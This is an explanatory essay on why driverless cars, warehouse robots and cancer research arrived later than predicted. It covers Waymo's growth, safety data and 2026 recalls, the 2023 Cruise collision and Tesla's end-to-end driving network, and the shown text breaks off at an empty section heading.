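# Why automation of driving, warehouse work and cancer research came later than predicted, and what robustness requires

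## What was predicted, and what counts as arrival

Driverless cars, warehouse robots and computational cancer research are long-running attempts to automate skilled work. During the 2010s, company heads and some scientists expected all three to replace older ways of working within a few years, but they took longer. A driverless car, unlike a supervised one, has no person aboard who is responsible for driving. Warehouse robots carry goods and move single items in and out of storage. Computational cancer research covers software that reads scans, suggests treatments or helps to design drugs.

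The delay needs explaining because, in a sense, the machines already worked. *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reports that by the end of 2015 a hacker named George Hotz had built a self-driving car in his garage in about a month, and Google was testing a prototype with no steering wheel. Software could read medical images so well that in 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter* (Vanian, 2021) recalls that people that year also hoped for commutes by robot car, cures for rare diseases and robots that cooked pizza. By 2021, companies were still testing the cars in a limited number of cities, the software was helping some health workers sort patients by urgency, and a well-known pizza-robot company had moved into food packaging.

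### Four milestones

Part of the trouble lies in the predictions themselves. "Self-driving cars by 2019" can mean at least four things, and they may lie decades apart:

- A demonstration. The machine does the task once, or for a while, in conditions that its makers chose.
- A limited paid service. Customers rely on the machine and pay for it, but only in certain places, at certain hours or by invitation.
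- A service available nearly everywhere. Most people who want it can have it where they live.
- Doing most of the work. The machine does the bulk of the driving, picking or treating, and people do what is left over.

These also apply loosely to medicine. A drug that shrinks tumours in mice is a demonstration, and a drug that a few hospitals offer is something like a limited service. Neither does much to reduce cancer deaths.

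Whether Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, fulfilled its prediction depends on what counts as arrival. It committed to opening a driverless taxi service in Phoenix, Arizona, at the end of 2018, and a taxi service did open. But in October 2019 it covered only part of the city, took only approved users and kept a safety driver behind the wheel, according to the Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?* (2019), a reprint from The Economist. It ran on wide, sunny streets that are among the easiest in the world to drive. This could be counted as a limited version of the promised service, or as a failure to deliver it because the taxis still had drivers. People in Phoenix who lived outside the zone had no service by either standard.

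Eight years later, Waymo has reached the stage of limited paid service. By December 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 US markets, up from about 50,000 a week in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). It has yet to operate nearly everywhere. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites state data showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week. If the national total is not far above 500,000, about seven in ten rides take place in California. Waymo is also far from doing most of the work. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* puts Uber's volume at more than a million passenger trips an hour, so Uber provides about as many rides in half an hour as Waymo does in a week, and most car journeys are not taxi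 rides.

### The predictions

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, made the best-known forecasts. In December 2015 he told Korosec that Tesla would have "complete autonomy in approximately two years", meaning a car that could drive on any road in any conditions. He attached two qualifications that people often leave out when they quote him. Regulators would need another year to approve the cars, and in some places five years or more. The cars would also have to be less likely to crash than a human driver, which makes the claim stronger. His estimate had more than halved in fifteen months, from five or six years.

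In October 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 (Fehrenbacher, 2016). An archived news report, News Sniffer's *Elon Musk says fully self-driving Tesla cars already being built*, adds that nobody would need to touch the wheel. This was a far smaller claim than his 2015 one, since a single demonstration with one car on one route and no customers would have satisfied it. Tesla had still not done it in March 2019, according to Business Insider's *Three years ago, Elon Musk said a Tesla car would be able* (2019), and by then Musk was promising cars that would need no driver intervention by 2020. Slow regulators are hardly an excuse for the missed demonstration, because a person could have sat in the driver's seat without touching the controls. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety drivers aboard and began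 driverless rides later, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

In November 2017 the president of General Motors, Dan Ammann, told investors that GM would launch commercial fleets of robotaxis (driverless taxis) in several dense cities in 2019 (The Star, *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019*, 2017). The cars would have no human backup driver (Associated Press, on the website of the television station WSVN). Ammann made the forecast conditional, saying GM would be ready "if we continue on our current rate of change" (The Drive, *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*). In July 2019 Ammann, by then head of GM's self-driving unit Cruise, postponed the launch without giving a new date (White, *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019*, 2019).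 GM left the robotaxi business in late 2024, after more than $10 billion in operating losses and less than $500 million in revenue (KQED, *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*).

In August 2016 Ford promised to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021, according to Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*. The press release, reproduced by Electrek (2016), described the vehicle as "high-volume", so a handful of test cars would not have fulfilled the promise. By 2019 Ford's next chief executive, Jim Hackett, was conceding that the industry had overestimated how soon such cars would come. In 2022 Ford disbanded Argo AI, the driverless-car venture it owned with Volkswagen, because it saw no path to profit for a number of years. A car with no wheel or pedals did later enter public service. Tesla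 introduced its two-seat Cybercab in Austin in September 2026 and in Dallas in November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

Some predictions were more cautious. In spring 2019 Scott Anderson, a director of Amazon's warehouse robotics, told reporters on a tour in Baltimore that the technology was at least ten years away from fully automating the processing of a single order, according to HR Reporter's *Amazon dismisses idea automation will eliminate all its warehouse jobs soon*. He dismissed the idea of a "lights-out" network, meaning warehouses with no people in them, within the next few years. Anderson had a reason to emphasize the role of human workers, because Amazon was under attack over working conditions and Gizmodo suspected that the tour was meant to counter the criticism. But his job was also to sell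 his company on robots, which gave him a reason to predict faster automation.

The cancer prediction is the oldest and by far the largest. On 11 February 2003, Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the US National Cancer Institute, gave his advisory board the goal "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015" (The Cancer Letter, *NCI Director Sets A Goal*, 2003). He was speaking of all cancer research, of which computing was only one part.

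How literally to take von Eschenbach is open to dispute. The institute's own interview with him, *2015* (Miller, 2003), uses the term "challenge goal", which is closer to a target set to make people work harder than to a forecast. He also told an audience at the UC Davis Cancer Center that the institute was not promising a "cure". On the most generous reading, he would have been satisfied if patients lived on with their disease under control. But more than 500,000 Americans a year were dying of cancer, according to CancerNetwork's *Progress With a Purpose*, a defence of the goal that starts by accepting that it may look impossible. At least one politician treated the goal as a timetable. In April 2005 Senator Arlen Specter asked what it would take to get there five years sooner, as von Eschenbach recounted in *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*.

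| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew von Eschenbach, National Cancer Institute, February 2003 | "Eliminate the suffering and death from cancer" | 2015 | Missed | The Cancer Letter |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" on any road, in any condition | About the end of 2017 | Missed; driverless rides began after June 2025, in a few cities | Korosec |
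| Ford, August 2016 | "High-volume", fully autonomous car for ride-hailing | 2021 | Missed; Ford disbanded Argo AI in 2022 | Electrek |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed; still not done in March 2019 | Fehrenbacher |
| Dan Ammann, General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxi fleets in several dense cities | 2019 | Missed; GM left the business in 2024 | The Star |
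| Waymo, for the end of 2018 | Driverless taxi service in Phoenix | End of 2018 | Partly met: limited service, with safety drivers | Star Tribune |
| Scott Anderson, Amazon, spring 2019 | Full automation of a single order is at least ten years away | Not before 2029 | Open | HR Reporter |

Six of these deadlines have passed, and nobody met any of them in full. The list overstates how often predictions fail, because people tend to remember bold predictions, and those fail more often than modest ones. It also doesn't show whether experts in general shared the optimism.

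### What a demonstration leaves out

In the conversation where he gave Korosec the two-year forecast, Musk also explained why demonstrations mislead. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," he said. He was talking about Hotz, who had proposed a bet that his software could keep a car in its lane along Interstate 405 from Los Angeles to San Diego. Musk declined the bet. He suspected that Hotz could make the software work on one stretch of road, but doubted that it would work on roads everywhere, all the time.

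Three properties separate a system that can drive one stretch of road from one that can drive everywhere, all the time: robustness, generality and ease of use. Robustness means working acceptably across the conditions that a system meets in use, including rare and unexpected ones. A kettle is robust if it boils in a freezing kitchen, with hard water, after someone has overfilled it. Generality is the range of places, objects or problems that a system handles without anyone re-engineering it. A chef's knife is more general than an egg slicer because it can cut most foods. Ease of use is how little specialist work it takes to install, run and maintain a system. A toaster is easier to use in this sense than a gas boiler, which needs a qualified fitter. A system can be useful without having all three properties, as an egg slicer is robust and easy to use but has almost no generality.

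Robustness is hard mainly because of the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. The Economist's example was a light aircraft that landed on a busy road in Washington State in August 2019. Drivers dealt with it, presumably without ever having practised, and nobody was hurt. Testing does not solve the problem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that there are 10,000 kinds of odd event on the roads, and that each kind occurs once in ten million miles. A car then meets an odd event every thousand miles, or about once a month if it is driven 12,000 miles a year. A test fleet that has covered a million miles has met around a thousand odd events, nearly all of different kinds, but has still not met roughly nine in ten of the kinds that exist.

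Engineers measure progress on rare cases in nines. Each added nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, as in going from 99% to 99.9% success. At 500,000 rides a week, 99% success means 5,000 failed rides a week, 99.9% means 500, and 99.9999% means one every two weeks. A demonstration gives almost no evidence about the later nines. A car that fails on one trip in ten has a 90% chance of completing a one-trip demonstration, and its makers can improve those odds by choosing the day.

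The later nines can also take a very long time. In 2018 Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated that for a launch in the early 2020s, interventions (occasions when a person must help, correct or rescue the car) would have to fall by more than 60% every year to reach 99.9999%. He did not believe they were falling anywhere near that fast. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, which quoted him, put the actual improvement at 20% in some years and single digits in others. At 60% a year, adding a nine takes about two and a half years; at 20% it takes a little over ten, and at 5% about forty-five. It is unclear whether Moore's 99.9999% refers to miles, trips or hours, and that choice alone can change a system's reliability figure by a nine or more, so these numbers are more useful for comparing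 rates of progress than for predicting an arrival year.

An easier way to make a system reliable is to have it attempt less. Its operating domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours, or of objects and layouts, in which a company or regulator has approved it to work. Ford promised a car at level 4 on the scale of SAE, an engineering society, which means driverless within a stated operating domain. Musk claimed in 2016 that Tesla's new cars already had the hardware for level 5, which has no such limits. Both companies used the words "fully autonomous", although Ford was promising much less.

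The operating domains of driverless taxi services can shrink as well as expand. Tesla's paid service ran only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in September 2026, but by mid-November it ran around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to the Hindi daily Amar Ujala (2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September. Two months later, after several traffic incidents, Waymo announced that it was taking its cars off all US freeways, according to FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*.

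## Waymo and Cruise: driverless taxis in mapped cities

Waymo's taxis drive only on streets that the company has mapped in advance. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi unit, worked the same way, and so does Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Mapping solves a good part of the driving problem in advance, such as working out where the lanes run and which traffic light applies to each lane. However, each new city requires a separate mapping project, and a map goes out of date whenever a road crew redirects traffic with cones.

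### How a city robotaxi works

To make the map, specialist drivers take cars full of sensors along every street in the planned area. The company turns the recordings into a three-dimensional model that shows the positions of kerbs, lane lines, signs and traffic lights to within a few centimetres. A driverless taxi then finds its own position by comparing the walls and kerbs around it with the model. Satellite navigation isn't accurate enough for this, because among tall buildings it can be wrong by more than the width of a lane.

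The map shows what doesn't move, and the car needs sensors to detect everything else. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has hit something 30 metres away, and many pulses together make a three-dimensional picture of the street, day or night. Radar does much the same with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it works better in rain and fog and directly measures how fast things are moving. Cameras capture colour and writing, so the car can tell a red light from a green one and read signs. Waymo's sixth-generation cars carry 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, with enough overlap that the car can still detect its surroundings if one lens is dirty.

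Suppose a delivery van has double-parked and a cyclist is approaching it from behind. Perception software turns the sensor readings into a list of objects: a van, stationary, 40 metres ahead; a cyclist, 25 metres ahead, moving at 5 metres a second. Prediction software then estimates several things each might do next. The cyclist will probably swing out around the van but might brake, and the van's driver might open a door. Planning software generates many possible paths for the taxi over the next few seconds and scores each for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress. The best path here is probably to hang back until the cyclist has passed the van. The computer repeats this cycle several times a second, because the cyclist may do something else.

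This is a modular system, built from separately designed parts, although many of those parts are learned networks. (Tesla trains a single network to go from camera images to steering.) When a modular system makes a mistake, engineers can find which part made it. The drawback is that a mistake in one part affects the parts that rely on it. If the perception software misses a person, the planning software treats that bit of road as empty.

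Engineers test a new version of the software in simulation before releasing it to the fleet. They replay recorded drives with details changed, such as a cyclist swerving, and check that the car still responds safely. Waymo had covered more than 20 billion simulated miles by 2021. Simulation is inexpensive and hurts nobody, but it tests only the variations that people or programs generate.

When the software can't handle a situation, the car slows or stops and sends a request to a remote worker, who looks through its cameras and answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggests a way around the obstacle. The car still does the driving. In California, Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles or so. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their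 Stripes*, argued in August 2023 that no car on public roads was truly self-driving, because each had a human aboard or watching remotely. That is a fair point about labour costs, but answering a question every 200 miles or so is very different from driving the car.

Remote help works best at low speed. A car doing 65 miles an hour covers almost 300 metres in ten seconds, and it can't safely stop in its lane to wait for an answer. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) makes the same point about sudden changes on fast roads, where Waymo has had some of its most serious problems.

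Waymo opens each new area in similar stages. Its plan for Germany, announced in August 2026, was to start by mapping streets and testing with specialists at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Employees usually ride next, then a limited number of outside customers, then anyone with the app. Waymo uses a "safety case" to decide when the software is ready. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. In California, Waymo also needs state permits.

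A driverless taxi company partly controls how hard the driving is, because it chooses the cities. Kara Kockelman, a civil engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said in KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) that Waymo and Tesla came to Austin because its regulations are permissive and it is friendly to new technology. She thought mild weather may have helped attract them to San Antonio. Waymo's northernmost service area is Denver.

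### From one project to 15 metropolitan areas

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. In 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in a prototype with no steering wheel, and in December 2016 the project became a separate company called Waymo. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, and in August 2023 California's utilities commission let both Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. By then, 14 years after the project began, Waymo served the public in two metropolitan areas.

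Waymo then grew quickly, and by March 2026 it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities. Rides had doubled about every seven months since May 2024, but they have probably grown much more slowly since March. In October the company's figure was still "more than 500,000", according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*, and in December UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* gave no newer figure. Waymo announces round numbers, so the actual figure may be higher, but California's data also point to a slowdown.

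Fifteen metropolitan areas is the best figure for Waymo's service in December 2026, though sources disagree. Waymo has claimed 15 since October, and Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, used the same number. Compton counted 14 in September. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month*, reproduced a Bloomberg table that lists 14 regions, but called them 13 in his introduction and added that San José would make 15. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave 13 in mid-November. The extra one may be Las Vegas, which is missing from Bloomberg's table but which the Bulgarian newspaper Sega named in November as a place that Waymo serves. The cars are unevenly spread across these areas. In September San Francisco had more than 1,200 and Los Angeles more than 900, while San Antonio, Denver,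 San Diego and Tampa had only dozens each.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported in November that a safety recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. This is the newest fleet figure, up from at least 3,800 in Herger's September count. Waymo's own figure of 500,000 rides a week works out to about 16 rides a day per car, or a little over 2 million a month for the fleet, so Herger's guess of 4 million trips a month looks far too high. He credited the San Francisco area alone with 1.4 million a month, which is close to the state's count for all of California.

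The clearest data on the business come from California, which requires operators to file detailed reports. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides there in the third quarter of 2026, 3% fewer than in the second, according to Hubbard. July and August were weak, probably because Waymo had taken its cars off freeways in May and only began to put them back at the end of July. Ridership reached a monthly record in September, 50% above September 2025.

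Over the same quarter the cars drove 33.3 million miles, 18% more than in the previous one, and 47.9% of those miles had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that cars may have been driving in new territory before it opened or been badly distributed while freeway service resumed. Empty miles cost money because they wear out the cars, which need remote help about as often as they do with a passenger aboard.

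Waymo has yet to make a profit, and press estimates put its annual revenue at more than $350 million, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. The Jaguar I-Pace that Waymo uses retails from $57,000, excluding the added sensors.

Baidu's Apollo Go is the nearest foreign equivalent to Waymo. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and more than 250,000 a week that October, a level Waymo had reached about half a year earlier. Baidu's purpose-built car costs less than $30,000, so the service could break even on much lower fares. Apollo Go's safety is harder for outsiders to judge because its Chinese fleet isn't subject to the American rules that make Waymo's crash reports public.

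### How safe the cars are

Waymo publishes the largest recent comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles driven with no driver aboard, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison group is all drivers of passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same areas. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the districts where its taxis spend the most time, since dense districts tend to have more crashes. They count crashes regardless of fault.

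| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

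Waymo wrote the study, which could bias it, but its analysts use methods that they have published in peer-reviewed journals. They take the crashes from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, did their own analysis and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo found a larger gap, but for a different set of crashes.

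The age of the cars explains very little of the difference in safety, even though Waymo's cars are new and many of the cars in the comparison are old and lack automatic braking. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than the newest human-driven cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

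Two features of the data may make Waymo look safer than it is. People fail to report many injury crashes to the police, so Waymo's analysts raise the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's cars also often crash with nobody inside to be hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied vehicle, and that this accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between automated and human crashes. If the ratio in Jang's data, which stop at 2024, held for Waymo's whole record, the reduction would be about 72% if every car had been occupied. As a rough estimate, making both corrections leaves a reduction of about 59%, which is still large. The airbag figures, which need less of both corrections, show 82% fewer crashes.

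Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rate is much higher in San Francisco. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles there and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's rates are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how Waymo's own driving differs between the two cities.

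Waymo improves least on human drivers in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, against an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. Usually the other driver runs into the robotaxi. Jang studied the more serious rear-end crashes of all American operators and found that automated cars hit the vehicle in front only about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. For human-driven cars, the two are equally common. The imbalance could partly reflect abrupt braking that surprises the driver behind, although Jang found no sign of this in the data.

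The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticized the data for covering only urban roads that Waymo had already mapped. Even over this many miles, there are too few deaths to conclude much about the death rate. Within those limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on the same streets.

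Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, even though the crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### What went wrong as the fleet grew

Most of Waymo's failures in 2025 and 2026 don't appear in crash rates, because the cars usually hit nothing. A taxi that illegally passes a stopped school bus puts children at risk, but it adds to the injury count only if someone is hurt.

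Waymo's failures around school buses are the hardest to excuse, because drivers in the United States must stop when a bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, and this happens on ordinary streets every school day. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after its taxis had passed buses with their lights flashing, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A recall of this kind is usually a software update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Federal investigators are separately looking into a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school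 in Santa Monica.

Another problem was that Waymo's software could slow a car for standing water and then drive into it anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. KEDT reported that floodwater washed one of the company's cars off a road in San Antonio. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to the regulator's letter to Waymo (NHTSA, 2026), and in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas. By October it had announced that the problem was fixed.

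Freeway roadworks have done the most damage to Waymo's service. Waymo began driving on California's freeways in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, and in May they drove between cones marking closed lanes in San Francisco seven times, according to a Road & Track report quoted in *As AI enteres the real world, it’s going to crash* (Sullivan, 2026). One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up through a construction zone while police chased it, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. Waymo left the freeways in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June (NHTSA, 2026). It began returning to freeways at the end of July.

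The fix failed, and the company recorded eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. They included three cars that entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day another Waymo tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo narrowed its operating domain on 6 November to keep its cars away from closures, but three days later three more drove into coned-off lanes. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere and recalled its whole fleet. Its cars are staying off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy. Waymo says nobody was hurt in any of the 11 incidents.

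Sullivan calls this "a ridiculous engineering failure" because roadworks are common, but no two sites look quite alike. Infobae describes moved cones, temporary barriers and workers' hand signals, which the car must interpret while its map shows an open lane. Even a common situation can have many rare variants, and on a freeway the car has little time to work out which one it faces.

Waymo's other November recall came from a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Then something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A human driver would remember the instruction even after losing sight of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

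A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a weakness in Waymo's remote-help system. A substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers and to traffic lights. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dead traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, GSMinfo explains, but many of them froze and sent requests for help, and there weren't enough remote workers to answer. Robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up the fire crew on its way to the substation. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times. Staff had to remove about 60 cars by hand, and the company suspended the service after the mayor demanded it.

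Each car's response was defensible, since stopping to ask for help is usually the safe choice. But a remote team has only enough staff for questions that arrive at different times from different places. Even in the third quarter of 2026, with a larger fleet, the team dealt with about 1,760 stops a day across California. The power cut produced nearly that many long stops in one city, and every stopped car made the streets harder for the others to navigate. A human taxi driver who is unsure what to do at a dead traffic light can decide without waiting for a colleague in another country to answer. Public hearings followed the power cut, and NHTSA's open reviews of Waymo's software cover unexpected blockages of public roads, according to Infobae. San Francisco now uses electronic boundaries to keep robotaxis out of large events.

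Marcus warned in 2023 that driverless cars would keep failing in "edge cases", his term for out-of-the-ordinary situations, however much data companies collected. The failures above support that prediction. He also called it "insane" to expand everywhere without a solution, but that claim has not held up so far, at least on the city streets where Waymo operates. The cars have met thousands of situations they couldn't handle, and mostly they blocked traffic or broke a rule without injuring anyone.

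### The Cruise collision

Within days of the August 2023 vote that let Cruise expand in San Francisco, one of its cars drove into wet concrete, and about ten lost contact with the company and stalled in a busy street. After another collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city, and Cruise agreed.

On the night of 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing at Fifth and Market Streets, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. The car stopped, then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

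The engineering firm Exponent analysed the collision for an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published in January 2024. It found that the software had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The cars were programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, which is sensible when another car has clipped a door. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the side cameras throughout, but the perception software neither identified nor tracked them, so the planning software pulled the car over as if nobody were there. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and stopped to look.

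Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to change the software. It estimated in its filing that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven only about 5 million driverless miles, so its testing could easily have missed the flaw. Over the 271 million miles that Waymo has now driven, an event that rare would happen about three to 27 times.

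Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging when they met regulators on 3 October, although more than 100 employees already knew about it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. They had decided to rely on the full video, which they played or tried to play, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The lawyers found no evidence of a deliberate plan to deceive, and attributed the failure to poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

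California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said it had at first seen only the part of the video up to the initial stop. Cruise disputed this, but within days it took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. In a settlement with federal prosecutors, it also admitted to filing a false report and paid $500,000.

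Cruise had gone back to testing in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston with people at the wheel by the time General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work on 10 December 2024. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It moved the engineers to driver-assistance features for its own cars.

### Why Waymo survived and Cruise did not

The two companies used much the same method, so lidar, maps and remote help can't explain the difference. Waymo may have been better at it. In November 2023 Cruise confirmed to CNBC that its cars got remote help every four or five miles, compared with one stop in about 200 miles for Waymo in 2026. The comparison is loose because Cruise included requests that its cars sent as a precaution, and Waymo has had three more years to improve. But different definitions alone are unlikely to explain a fortyfold gap.

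Waymo also expanded more slowly. It spent years in the easy suburbs of Phoenix before it sold driverless rides in San Francisco. Cruise started in San Francisco and announced new cities, including Dallas, Miami and Nashville, in the months before the collision. Cruise therefore had less time to find rare faults while its fleet was small.

Candour may also help explain why California treated Waymo more leniently than Cruise. Waymo's cars have also frightened passengers and failed to follow police instructions, and California has called them an "imminent hazard", but the state barred them only from freeways. That may be because nobody was hurt or because Waymo reported the incidents, and one case of each kind is not enough to tell which. However, the DMV gave misrepresentation as one of its grounds for suspending Cruise, and Cruise would have removed that ground by describing the dragging on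 the first day.

Losing its permits contributed to Cruise's end, but the company was testing again in 2024 and General Motors could have kept paying for it. General Motors had good reason to stop, having lost more than $10 billion on a business outside its main trade. Waymo's backers kept investing, and it raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, six weeks before General Motors stopped funding Cruise. Waymo still loses money, so its survival also depends on investors who are willing to wait.

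## Tesla: one learned driver for every road

Waymo makes its cars dependable in one city before it moves to the next. Tesla instead built a system that will attempt almost any road, and is still trying to make it dependable enough to work without a driver. Tesla's cars have cameras but no lidar, and they follow an ordinary navigation map instead of a detailed model of each street. Tesla sells the system to car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The owner has to watch the road and is responsible for the driving. Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of FSD.

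Tesla's older software was partly modular. Learned networks detected lanes and vehicles, and about 300,000 lines of hand-written code controlled how the car responded to them. In version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla replaced most of that code with a network. This made the system largely end-to-end, meaning that one network is trained to go directly from sensor input to action. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in an October 2025 talk that the network takes in about 30 seconds of video, along with the route and the car's own motion, and outputs two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration.

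### Learning from human drivers

Training starts with recordings that pair camera video with a human driver's actions. Suppose the driver turned the wheel five degrees left, but the untrained network, given the same video, outputs two degrees right. A training program measures the gap, then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the gap smaller. It repeats this over millions of clips. The network learns to stop at red lights from clips of drivers doing so, so nobody has to write a rule for it.

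Tesla's system learns bad habits as well as good ones from human drivers, so the company has to choose which drivers to copy. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes staff who graded clips of human driving, looking for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

Tesla's main advantage is the number of cars it can learn from. According to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, owners drove 9.48 billion miles with FSD switched on in a recent twelve-month period. An odd event that occurs once in ten million miles, as in the earlier invented example, would happen to Tesla's customers about 950 times a year, compared with about 27 times in Waymo's whole driverless record.

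### Why copying is not enough

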